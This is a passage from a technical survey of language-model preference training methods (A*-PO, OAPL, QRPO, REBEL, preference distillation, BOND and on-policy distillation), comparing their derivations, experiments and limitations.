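| Starting model | 62.8 | 30.6 | – | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 34.7 | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 34.3 | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 |

A*-PO's clearest advantage is its shorter training time. The reduction was similar at the smaller model sizes, where A*-PO took 6.9 and 8.8 hours, compared with 15.0 and 18.3 for GRPO. All the methods improved at about the same rate per step, so A*-PO is faster because each step takes less time. It also uses much less memory than PPO, which trains a critic, and REBEL, which processes two responses at once, but its memory advantage over GRPO is negligible.

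The accuracy figures show only that A*-PO performs about as well as the other methods. With 500 test problems, the standard error is about 2 points, which is more than A*-PO's lead on MATH500, and on the two smaller models another method scored slightly higher. GRPO also had only two responses per prompt, which is few for a method that compares each response with its group. A*-PO's low KL divergence is partly due to its larger penalty weight, which was 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for PPO and GRPO and zero for REBEL.

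The saving matters more when responses are long. In another experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a context of up to 16,384 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, while REBEL ran out of memory. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

### OAPL and stale responses

Large training systems often generate text on one set of machines and update the model on another, so the generating machines run an older copy of the policy. PPO and GRPO are designed for responses from the current policy. To correct for the mismatch, developers usually use importance weights, multiplying each token's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that generated it. These ratios become erratic as the two models drift apart, so developers cap them or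 discard tokens.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* introduced OAPL in 2026. OAPL uses no importance weights. If the value estimate is accurate and coverage is good, its squared loss has the same minimum on stale responses as on fresh ones.

In OAPL, the lagged model that generates the text also serves as the reference policy. It writes eight responses to each prompt, which are used both to estimate the prompt's value and to train the policy. After L updates, OAPL copies the trainer's weights to the generating model and discards the old responses. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves from the original model over many rounds. That may be harmless when a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model it would remove the usual safeguard against exploiting the reward model's errors.

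The mathematics experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and synchronised the two copies every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline had importance weights and used responses at most one update old. OAPL scored higher than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's responses are, collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. OAPL training also remained stable with a lag of 100 updates.

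In the code experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the training set of DeepCoder, an open model trained with a version of GRPO. The researchers removed the problems with no correct solution and trained on this fixed set for one pass, or about 400 updates. They then generated new solutions to 4,000 problems and trained for four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, using about 200,000 training responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. DeepCoder's early responses had a lower length limit, and if each of those counts as half a response, its total is 580,000.

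The saving in data is large enough to remain convincing despite some doubts about the scores. The researchers picked the best of four OAPL checkpoints using the same benchmark they used to score it. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured themselves.

### The dispute over OAPL's threshold

OAPL trains on stale data, so it lacks A*-PO's protection against errors in the value estimate, and its threshold matters more. Like A*-PO, OAPL uses two settings of β, 1 for the value estimate and 0.001 for the loss. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* that using two settings departs from OAPL's theory and is the reason OAPL works.

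They start from the fact that every response in a group counts towards its own threshold. A correct answer therefore raises its own threshold, so on average correct answers face a higher threshold than wrong ones. They prove that with a single β and a finite group, the target probabilities then add up to less than one. Since a policy's probabilities must add up to one, training has to push some above their targets, and it overshoots most on the responses whose probabilities were already meant to increase most. They call this regime unstable because small errors in the threshold can produce large changes in the policy.

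The effect is mild in the earlier example. If the true success rate is 25%, β is 1/2 and groups have eight responses, the targets add up to 0.94. The resulting policy is right 66% of the time, compared with 71% for the optimal policy. It is too aggressive only relative to the biased targets. The argument is stronger for small β, because a slight error in the threshold then becomes a large error in the target log-ratio.

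A large β₁ avoids the unstable regime by moving the threshold towards the group's average reward. When 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The estimated value is 0.36 with β₁ = 1 and 0.999 with β₁ = 0.001. Sakhi and colleagues propose using the group's average reward minus β as the threshold, which needs no second setting. Large advantages then have a weaker effect than the exponential formula implies. They call this weaker effect pessimism.

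They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with groups of four. Their version remained stable at β values from 0.1 down to 0.001 and at lags from 32 to 256 updates, while OAPL collapsed at small β and became erratic at long lags. However, they ran OAPL with a single β, whereas the original OAPL paper reported stable training with two, at lags of 100 and about 400. The experiment is therefore good evidence that OAPL needs the second β, but weaker evidence about how OAPL performs with both.

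*KARL* (2026) uses OAPL in a larger system to train GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search collections of documents. Training used groups of eight responses per prompt and at most three rounds of generation. Accuracy on questions with hard-to-find answers rose from 44.7% to 59.6%, and the average score on a report-writing task rose from 0.66 to 0.85 out of 1.

The same work tests the practice of dropping problems that the model never solves. Of the search questions that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts, the model answered 37% correctly at least once after a round of training that left those questions out. Part of this is chance, because a model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. But the result still suggests that developers should sample such questions again after each round instead of discarding them permanently.

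### The responses and rewards that both methods need

A*-PO needs no comparison labels. It samples eight responses per prompt in the first stage, then only one per prompt at each training step. Over the 25 passes in the MATH experiments, that came to 33 responses per prompt, while GRPO generated 50. OAPL also needs no comparison labels, but it trains on groups of responses to the same prompt, and the other responses in the group help set the threshold for each response.

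Both methods also need scores for several new responses to each prompt, which a log of user ratings does not provide. In practice, a reward model would have to supply them, and reward models are usually trained on paired responses.

The main experiments on both methods avoid this difficulty because a program can check whether an answer or a piece of code is correct. Even the reports in *KARL* are graded against reference answers. None of these results measures human preferences, so they do not show that eight samples would be enough when a preference model assigns the scores and a few rare, high-scoring responses can dominate the average.

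Zhang proposes KLPO, which trains on one response per prompt and does not estimate a value. At each position in the response, KLPO takes the gradient for the token that the generating model chose and subtracts the average gradient over the tokens it could have chosen. Any constant that applies to the whole prompt, including V*, cancels on average, even when the response is stale. Sampling one extra token at each position is enough to estimate the subtracted average without bias, so KLPO can use these tokens in place of a second response. However, KLPO aims to improve the generating model one token at a time, and the combined result generally differs from the optimal policy for whole responses. Zhang's paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to future work.

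## QRPO: turning rewards into quantiles so that the value is known

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces each response's score with the response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. V* then becomes a known number that is the same for every prompt, whereas A*-PO and OAPL keep the original reward and estimate V* from samples. With V* known, the policy can learn from one response at a time on a fixed dataset.

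### Deriving the normaliser

The normaliser is a sum over every text the model could write, but texts with the same reward differ only in their probabilities. Grouping them by reward gives

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) · exp(r/β)

where P_ref(r|x) is the chance that a response from the reference policy has reward r. Z therefore depends only on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed, and anyone who knew that distribution could calculate Z exactly. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for example, V* would be μ + σ²/(2β).

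Real reward distributions are unknown and differ from prompt to prompt. QRPO gives them all the same shape by replacing the reward with the quantile reward:

R_q(x,y) = the chance that a random reference response to x scores no higher than y

A response that scores at least as well as 80% of the reference policy's responses has a quantile reward of 0.8. If ties are rare, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of the responses are in the bottom 30%, and the same goes for any other percentage.

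Z is now the average of exp(t/β) over values of t between 0 and 1:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The formula contains nothing about the prompt, the reward model or the reference policy. Putting it into the squared loss that DRO uses gives QRPO's loss for a single response:

[R_q(x,y) − β log(β(e^(1/β) − 1)) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

The middle term is V*. When β is 0.1 or less, V* is almost exactly 1 + β log β, and Matrenok and colleagues use this approximation in training.

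At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and V* is 0.77. A response at the 77th percentile should therefore keep its probability, while better responses should become more likely and worse ones less likely.

| Percentile | Quantile reward minus V* | Target log-ratio | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | +0.23 | +2.30 | 10 |
| 90th | +0.13 | +1.30 | 3.7 |
| 77th | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50th | −0.27 | −2.70 | 0.07 |
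| 10th | −0.67 | −6.70 | 0.001 |

A policy that met these targets would give 90% of its probability to the top 23% of the reference policy's responses. No response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however good it is.

A smaller β raises the threshold, to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. Matrenok and colleagues checked these thresholds on a preference dataset where the average quantile reward was 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. At β = 0.1, training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, it made both less likely, as expected, since 0.91 is below the threshold for those values.

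### Why they avoid sampling Z

The case for changing the reward rests on how hard the original Z is to estimate. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an estimate of log Z from n sampled responses has a standard error of roughly

√((e^(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

The table shows how many samples would bring this down to 1 when σ = 1.

| β | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
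| 0.3 | 67,000 |
| 0.2 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^43 |

The figure of 10^40 samples that Matrenok and colleagues give comes from the last row. They round e^100 to 10^40, although it is nearer 10^43. A simpler argument gives a smaller number, but still far more samples than anyone could draw. At β = 0.1, most of Z comes from rewards around ten standard deviations above the average, and a normal variable gets that high about once in 10^23 draws.

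A*-PO and OAPL nevertheless work with eight samples per prompt, because they estimate the value with a larger β (1/2 for A*-PO and 1 for OAPL) and their rewards can only be 0 or 1. With such rewards, if the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the same standard of accuracy requires at most (1 − p)/p samples, however small β is. That is 3 samples for a problem it solves a quarter of the time, and 19 for one it solves 5% of the time. Z is also much easier to estimate if a reward model's scores are capped not far above their usual values, so the figure of 10^40 doesn't show that sampling is impossible for reward models in general.

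The difficulty depends on the ratio σ/β in the formula, so β alone doesn't determine it. ArmoRM, the reward model in QRPO's chat experiments, gave the models average scores between about 0.12 and 0.20. With scores in this narrow range, REBEL, which uses them directly, did best with a β of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. Quantile rewards always lie between 0 and 1, which makes β comparable across tasks.

### Results against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

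Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, three methods that learn from pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, both trained by imitation to follow instructions. The chat data came from UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. A stronger Llama model generated the responses in Magpie-Air.

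The researchers trained 225 models with each method. For every combination of model and dataset, they tried nine settings of β and the learning rate with each of six ways of preparing the data, and they added nine runs on a coding task. The preparations differed in whether the model first imitated the preferred responses, and in whether it then trained on the dataset's responses or on new ones it had written itself. The researchers chose the best model on one set of prompts and tested it on another, and they say earlier work on offline alignment had not taken this precaution.

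The table shows length-corrected win rates against an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The starting Llama model won about 18% of the time, and the starting Mistral model about 27%.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
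| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO clearly beat DPO on Llama, by 3 points on one dataset and 10 on the other, but beat SimPO by only 1 to 3 points. On Mistral, it was level with SimPO. Without the length correction, QRPO scored lower than DPO on Mistral, with 46.6% against 49.8% on Magpie-Air and 36.7% against 39.0% on UltraFeedback. The error bars cover only the randomness of sampling from a trained model, because repeating all the training runs would have cost too much.

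The scores from ArmoRM are less favourable to QRPO. All four methods trained on ArmoRM's scores or on preferences based on them, apart from some runs on UltraFeedback's original labels. QRPO did not have the highest average ArmoRM score in any of the four columns, though it was within the margin of error of SimPO for Llama on Magpie-Air. It led on Llama only after a correction for length. Matrenok and colleagues report that QRPO's implicit rewards favour long responses less than DPO's do.

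In the coding task, the Llama model wrote 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 LeetCode problems, and the reward was the share of test cases that a solution passed. The average pass rate on the test problems was 20.9% for the starting model, 22.3% for SimPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 30.2% for DPO and 32.7% for QRPO. The gap between DPO and QRPO is best read as a tie, because the test set had only about 114 problems and, on a validation set of similar size, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%.

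Matrenok and colleagues explain QRPO's score by saying that paired methods lose information when they turn pass rates into preferences. That explanation doesn't fit REBEL, which learns from the actual difference between two pass rates and still did worse than DPO. QRPO also loses information, because it keeps only the ranks of the pass rates.

All four methods also trained on the same pairs of responses, but QRPO treated the two responses in each pair as separate examples. The experiments therefore show that a method can match the paired methods without comparisons, but they don't test it on data with one response per prompt. They also leave out KTO and DRO, the closest alternatives, so they can't show whether a known value works better than a shared reference point or a learned value.

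### How many reference responses QRPO needs

QRPO removes the error in V* but introduces one in the quantile, which it estimates from a sample of reference responses. For a response whose true quantile is q, the standard error with n reference responses is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.16 when n is ten. Unlike an estimate of V*, the estimated quantile is correct on average, even with a single reference response, provided the sample excludes the training response.

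With one reference response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as well as the reference and 0 if it scores worse. For a response at the 95th percentile, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true quantile in 95% of cases. For a response at the 50th percentile, the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

This explains what Matrenok and colleagues found when they varied the number of reference responses for Llama on Magpie-Air. When the model trained on its own responses, which fall anywhere in the ranking, its reward rose steadily with more reference responses. When it trained on the dataset's responses, which came from a stronger model and mostly ranked near the top, one or three reference responses were enough. At β = 0.1, training on the model's own responses worked better once there were a few reference responses. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses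 gave the best results overall, and the model's own responses needed many reference responses to come close.

The main experiments used one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air, three for UltraFeedback and 20 for LeetCode. The best settings also had a small β, and together these make QRPO much cruder than it looks from its formula. On Magpie-Air, the best β was 0.0003 for both models, which puts V* at 0.998. A response that beats its one reference response is 0.002 above this threshold, while a response that loses is 0.998 below it. The first updates therefore push the probability of losing responses down about 400 times as hard as they push that of winning ones up. In every run with the best settings, including those on UltraFeedback and LeetCode, training initially raised a response's probability only if none of its reference responses scored higher.

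At β = 0.0003, replacing the exact V* with 1 would hardly alter those first updates. QRPO's best chat results are therefore weak evidence that it works because the normaliser is known exactly. Matrenok and colleagues consider such a small β unsuitable for training a general-purpose model, because the loss mostly lowers probabilities without controlling where the probability goes. They recommend several rounds at a larger β, with a new reference policy each round.

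### What ranking discards

Ranks record the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps. Suppose the reference policy's answers to one prompt score between 7.0 and 7.1, and its answers to another score between 1 and 9. QRPO sets the same targets for both prompts. On the first, it changes the policy a lot for a negligible improvement, and if differences of 0.1 are only noise in the reward model, it trains the policy on that noise. With the original scores and the same β, the policy would hardly change on the first prompt. Similarly, a dangerous answer that ranks last on one prompt gets the same target as a harmless answer that ranks last on another.

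Quantile rewards also don't distinguish a response slightly better than anything the reference policy generates from one that is far better, since both get a reward of 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ranks become less informative as the policy improves beyond the reference policy, which is another reason to update the reference policy between rounds.

QRPO does allow some reshaping. Developers can apply any function f to the quantile, as long as the resulting normaliser is finite:

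Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

One choice of f gives the rewards a normal distribution, and the logarithm gives a policy that imitates picking the best of several samples. But f is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the actual gaps in reward between one prompt's responses. Matrenok and colleagues prove that for a wide class of increasing functions, the choice of f makes less and less difference to the optimal policy as β shrinks. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

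QRPO needs the reward only to rank responses. A reward model can therefore exaggerate some gaps between responses and compress others without doing harm, as long as it ranks them correctly. Developers can also use rankings from people or an AI judge instead of scores.

### Rewards with only a few values

Quantile rewards are uniformly distributed only when ties are rare, so the formula for Z fails when a program marks answers only as correct or incorrect. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, every correct answer has a quantile reward of 1 and every wrong answer has 1 − p. With p = 25% and β = 0.1, the usual threshold of 0.77 would require correct answers to become ten times as likely, which is impossible because their total probability is already 25%.

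For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues suggest counting how often each value occurs among the reference responses. For correct and incorrect answers this gives

Z(x) = (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β) + p · exp(1/β)

In the example, V* becomes 0.88, and the optimal policy solves the problem 80% of the time. But the value now differs between prompts, and developers have to estimate it by sampling, which QRPO was meant to avoid.

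Another drawback is that the extra reward for being correct is smallest on the hardest problems, because the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is 1 − (1 − p) = p. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it only 8% of the time. With ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 and the same β, it would solve it more than 99% of the time. Since Z is easy to estimate for rewards of 0 and 1 anyway, A*-PO's approach seems better suited to them. Matrenok and colleagues did not test the version of QRPO for rewards with few possible values, and chose the share of tests passed as their coding reward partly because it is close to continuous.

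### Use in the Apertus models

Swiss researchers used QRPO to train Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference stage in which the model wrote ten reference responses to each prompt. The researchers used these responses to estimate the quantiles and also trained on them, alongside responses from other models.

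According to an earlier, longer version of the paper, *Apertus* (2025), the rewards for most prompts came from a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. For controversial topics, another language model rated each response from 1 to 9 on how well it followed a charter of Swiss constitutional values. Comparing responses two at a time had worked slightly better in tests but took more computation, so the researchers used it only to rank the five highest-rated responses. QRPO could combine ratings and comparisons because it depends only on the final order of the responses.

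The researchers also divided β by the length of the response, which gave an average of about 0.03. The threshold then increases with length, from 0.85 for a response of 100 tokens to 0.95 for one of 500, so a longer response has to rank higher before its probability rises. They adjusted the normaliser to match, but the target probabilities still add up to one only if rank and length are unrelated among the reference responses, and they are often related.

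To compare QRPO with DPO, the Apertus team selected responses near the top and bottom of each prompt's ranking. DPO used these responses as pairs, while QRPO used each one separately. The two methods performed similarly on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one. This is useful evidence that QRPO works at a larger scale, but it isn't independent, since all three of QRPO's inventors worked on Apertus.

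The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) announced the next version in July 2026. For that version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of DPO on a fixed dataset, DPO on fresh responses and several ways of combining the two.

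## Distillation from reward models and teachers

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another model's outputs. In preference training, the model being copied can be a reward model or a teacher, which is a language model that already behaves as developers want. A good model's scores contain more information than the preference labels developers usually derive from them. For example, if a reward model scores one response 1 point above another, Bradley–Terry labels sampled from those scores favor the first response 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, while the scores themselves give the same 1-point gap every time.

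Many forms of distillation still need two responses to each prompt, but do not need a human to compare them. A few train on one response at a time.

### Matching reward gaps

*REBEL* (2024) treats reinforcement learning as a series of least-squares problems, without PPO's critic or clipping. In each round, the current policy π_k writes two responses to every prompt and a reward model scores them. The next policy minimises the average of

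[β log(π(y₁|x)/π_k(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_k(y₂|x)) − (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))]²

V* cancels, as it does in DPO. Value-based calibration (VCB) applies this loss offline, with the original reference policy in place of π_k. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) also fits the policy to a reward model's scores offline. Later work calls this method d-DPO.

### Matching preference probabilities

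*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that REBEL has no statistical reason to square the error instead of, say, taking its absolute value. Its alternative, preference distillation, converts the two scores into a probability p̂ = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), known as a soft label. It then trains the policy to reproduce that probability by minimising

−p̂ log p_π − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p_π)

where p_π is the chance that y₁ beats y₂ according to the policy. Kim and colleagues compute p_π from the gap between implicit rewards, as DPO does. *Beyond RLHF* computes it from the policy's probabilities alone and adds the KL penalty as a separate term. If p̂ is 1 for the preferred response, the formula becomes DPO's loss.

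Soft labels put less weight on gaps that are already large. Suppose the reward gap is 2 and the policy's gap is 0 for one pair, and the gaps are 8 and 6 for another. The squared loss is 4 for both pairs. The soft-label loss exceeds its minimum by 0.33 for the first pair but by only 0.0015 for the second, because gaps of 6 and 8 both mean near certainty.

The scale of the scores therefore matters. Kim and colleagues multiplied the scores from ArmoRM, the reward model in QRPO's chat experiments, by 100 before computing soft labels. This raises the label for a score gap of 0.02 from 0.505, which is close to no preference, to 0.88.

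In *Beyond RLHF*, preference distillation slightly outperformed REBEL. GPT-4 preferred the distilled models' summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 73.8% of the time at 2.8 billion parameters and 83.9% at 6.9 billion, compared with 71.0% and 82.5% for REBEL. The comparison with DPO is less clear. DPO's win rates were 47.3% and 55.6%, but it learned only from a fixed dataset. In chat tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, preference distillation scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval (54.5 to 44.7) but lower on Arena-Hard (41.9 to 45.1).

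Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, keep the human labels as well. Their method, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the dataset and then minimises

α · (DPO loss) + (1 − α) · (soft-label loss)

This amounts to using a soft label of α + (1 − α)p̂ for the response people preferred. If the preference model gives that response a 70% chance of being preferred (p̂ = 0.7) and α is 0.5, the label is 0.85. The loss is then lowest at an implicit-reward gap of 1.73, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

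It is not obvious why this should help, since the preference model learns from the same data as the policy and can't add information. Zhang and colleagues argue that a preference model is less prone to fitting wrong labels, because it turns the network's internal state into a single number, while a policy expresses its preferences through the probabilities of every token. When they flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the preference model could not. In their main controlled test, a separate reward model replaced the human judges and set the true preference probabilities, which the preference model estimated more accurately than a DPO policy did.

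In that test, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DP3O had an average win rate of 68.0%, against 63.3% for DPO and 64.6% for d-DPO. Iterative DPO, which labels fresh responses over three rounds, reached 72.7%, though Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to it. DP3O trained faster, taking 1.55 hours against 2.67 for iterative DPO. Its gains over DPO were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, it scored 17.6 against DPO's 15.1 with Mistral-7B, and 19.3 against 18.2 with Llama-3-8B.

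| Method | Responses per prompt | Training signal | Human comparison of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 2, from the current policy | Difference in scores | Not needed |
| Value-based calibration | 2, generated in advance | Difference in scores | Not needed |
| Preference distillation | 2, generated in advance or fresh | Soft label | Not needed |
| DP3O | 2, from the dataset | Soft label and original label | Needed |

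The last column covers only the training of the policy, not of the reward model.

### What happens when REBEL repeats its update

REBEL's penalty measures each round's change from the previous policy, not from the original reference policy π₀. Kim and colleagues argue that the changes therefore accumulate. If each round finds its exact solution, the first multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from the normaliser, and the next does the same to the result. After K rounds,

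π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(K · r(x,y)/β)

which is what a single round would give with a penalty weight of β/K. The table applies this to the earlier example with responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, at β = 1.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

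The policy reaches the optimum after one round and then collapses onto C. Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the collapsed policy earns the highest average reward, which is what REBEL's theory guarantees. But it no longer solves the penalised problem, and it has lost its variety, so it has no other answer to give if the reward model is wrong about C. The same compounding affects any method that replaces its reference policy between rounds, including OAPL.

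Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. Fixed regularisation puts π₀ back into the loss in place of π_k. Each round then has the same target, and only the responses are new. Reward calibration keeps π_k in the loss but subtracts the implicit reward that the policy has already gained:

r̂_k(x,y) = r(x,y) − β_c log(π_k(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

With β_c = β, this gives REBEL the same loss as fixed regularisation. After one round in the example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, so all three calibrated rewards equal 1.03, which is V*. Their differences are therefore zero, and training stops at the optimum. If β_c is somewhat smaller than β, exact updates move the policy further but still converge to the one that would be optimal with a penalty weight of β_c.

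To test the argument, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five rounds. REBEL's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose to 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while the calibrated version climbed steadily to 44.1. This fits the prediction, but the differences are small. The formula also explains the timing poorly. REBEL used a β of 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² after that. Each round contributes in proportion to 1/β, so exact updates would have produced 99% of the tilt in the first round. On-policy DPO, which learned from preference labels, reached 45.4 in three rounds.

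### A teacher's values as reward shaping

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, use a large teacher to help a small model learn from ordinary preference pairs. Their method, teacher value-based knowledge distillation (TVKD), adds a bonus for each token to DPO. It relies on a result from *From r to Q\** (2024), which shows that the raw token scores of a DPO-trained model can serve as estimates of future reward. From the teacher's scores Q(s,a) for each possible next token a, TVKD calculates the value of a partly written text s:

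V_T(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The value is high when the text has many promising continuations. A token's bonus is the value after the token minus the value before it. If B(y) is the sum of the bonuses over a response, the loss is

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − α[B(y_w) − B(y_l)])

where α sets the teacher's influence. This main version omits the reference policy, though Kwon and colleagues also derive one that includes it.

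Reinforcement learning researchers have known since 1999 that adding a bonus equal to the change in value at each step, called potential-based reward shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the values before and after three tokens are 2.0, 2.5, 1.8 and 3.0, the bonuses are +0.5, −0.7 and +1.2. They add up to 1.0, the last value minus the first, because the values in between cancel. The first value belongs to the prompt, so it is the same for every response. If finished responses also share one value, usually zero, they all receive the same total bonus and their ranking doesn't change. Bonuses based on each token's probability under the teacher don't cancel this way, so they can change which response is best.

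The guarantee doesn't fit TVKD as well as Kwon and colleagues suggest, because the final value can differ between y_w and y_l. Their proof leaves this value in the total and treats it as harmless because it depends only on the end state, but in text generation the end state is the whole response. Setting the final value to zero would make B(y_w) equal to B(y_l) and remove the bonus from the loss, so TVKD can affect training only through the term that breaks the guarantee. TVKD adjusts the size of the gap DPO requires between the two responses, according to the value the teacher assigns to each finished text.

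That adjustment may still be useful. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, TVKD scored 3.97 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions graded by a language model, against 3.70 for DPO. Using the teacher's log-probabilities as the bonus instead lowered the score to 3.43. But Kwon and colleagues report that the summed bonus identified the preferred response in only 26% of pairs, and log-probabilities did so in 20%. Guessing would give 50%, so it is unclear what the student learns about human preferences from the bonus.

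### Reward regression and best-of-N with one response

The simplest way to distil a reward model using one response at a time is to regress β times the log-ratio on the response's score minus V*(x). DRO-V, A*-PO and QRPO all do this in some form, so they can be seen as reward distillation too.

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to use a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that this works well but takes a lot of compute, because each answer requires generating N responses. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) distill this procedure by training the policy to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected.

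The target has a simple formula. Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below y. If ties are rare, best-of-N returns y with probability

π_N(y|x) ≈ N · q^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x)

because any of the N attempts could be y, and each of the other N − 1 must score lower. With N = 16, the best possible response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. A response at the 83rd percentile keeps its probability. This is the same target as QRPO's with the logarithm of the quantile as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1), so its normaliser is also known.

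BOND measures the distance to this target with the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions. One direction averages over the responses that best-of-N selects, and reducing it trains the policy to imitate them. The other averages over the policy's own responses, and reducing it trains the policy to avoid responses that best-of-N would rarely select. Variational best-of-N (vBoN) uses only the second. Best-of-N distillation needs no comparison labels, but it still needs extra samples for each prompt. Finding a winner to imitate takes several responses, and although a policy can learn from its own responses one at a time, estimating q takes other responses to the same prompt.

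BOND can use a small N because it measures progress against a moving anchor, a copy of the policy that follows it slowly during training. The best of four responses from a best-of-4 policy is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original, so repeated rounds approach the effect of a large N. Like REBEL's updates, these rounds compound. K exact rounds of best-of-N amount to best-of-N^K, so eventually only the highest-scoring responses remain. In Sessa and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemma models, BOND outperformed other reinforcement learning algorithms on several benchmarks.

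### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses a teacher that can judge every token of a single response:

1. The student, which is the policy in training, writes one response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. Each token's training signal is log π_T − log π_θ, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
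4. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.30. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes this as the most common version, and as a lightweight one because it uses only the tokens the student wrote. On average, training on this signal reduces KL(π_θ‖π_T) at each token.

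Distillation from a teacher doesn't need a second response because the teacher's probabilities add up to one. Matching the teacher over whole responses is the same as maximising the usual penalised objective with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The normaliser Z is then the sum of π_ref · (π_T/π_ref) = π_T over all responses, so Z = 1 and V* = 0 for every prompt.

The signal is also much denser than a score, since a 500-token response gets 500 numbers instead of one. But each number concerns only its own token. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out that when an agent acts over many steps, the teacher rates each token without information about how the episode ends. A token to which the teacher gives a high probability may lead the student into a situation it can't handle.

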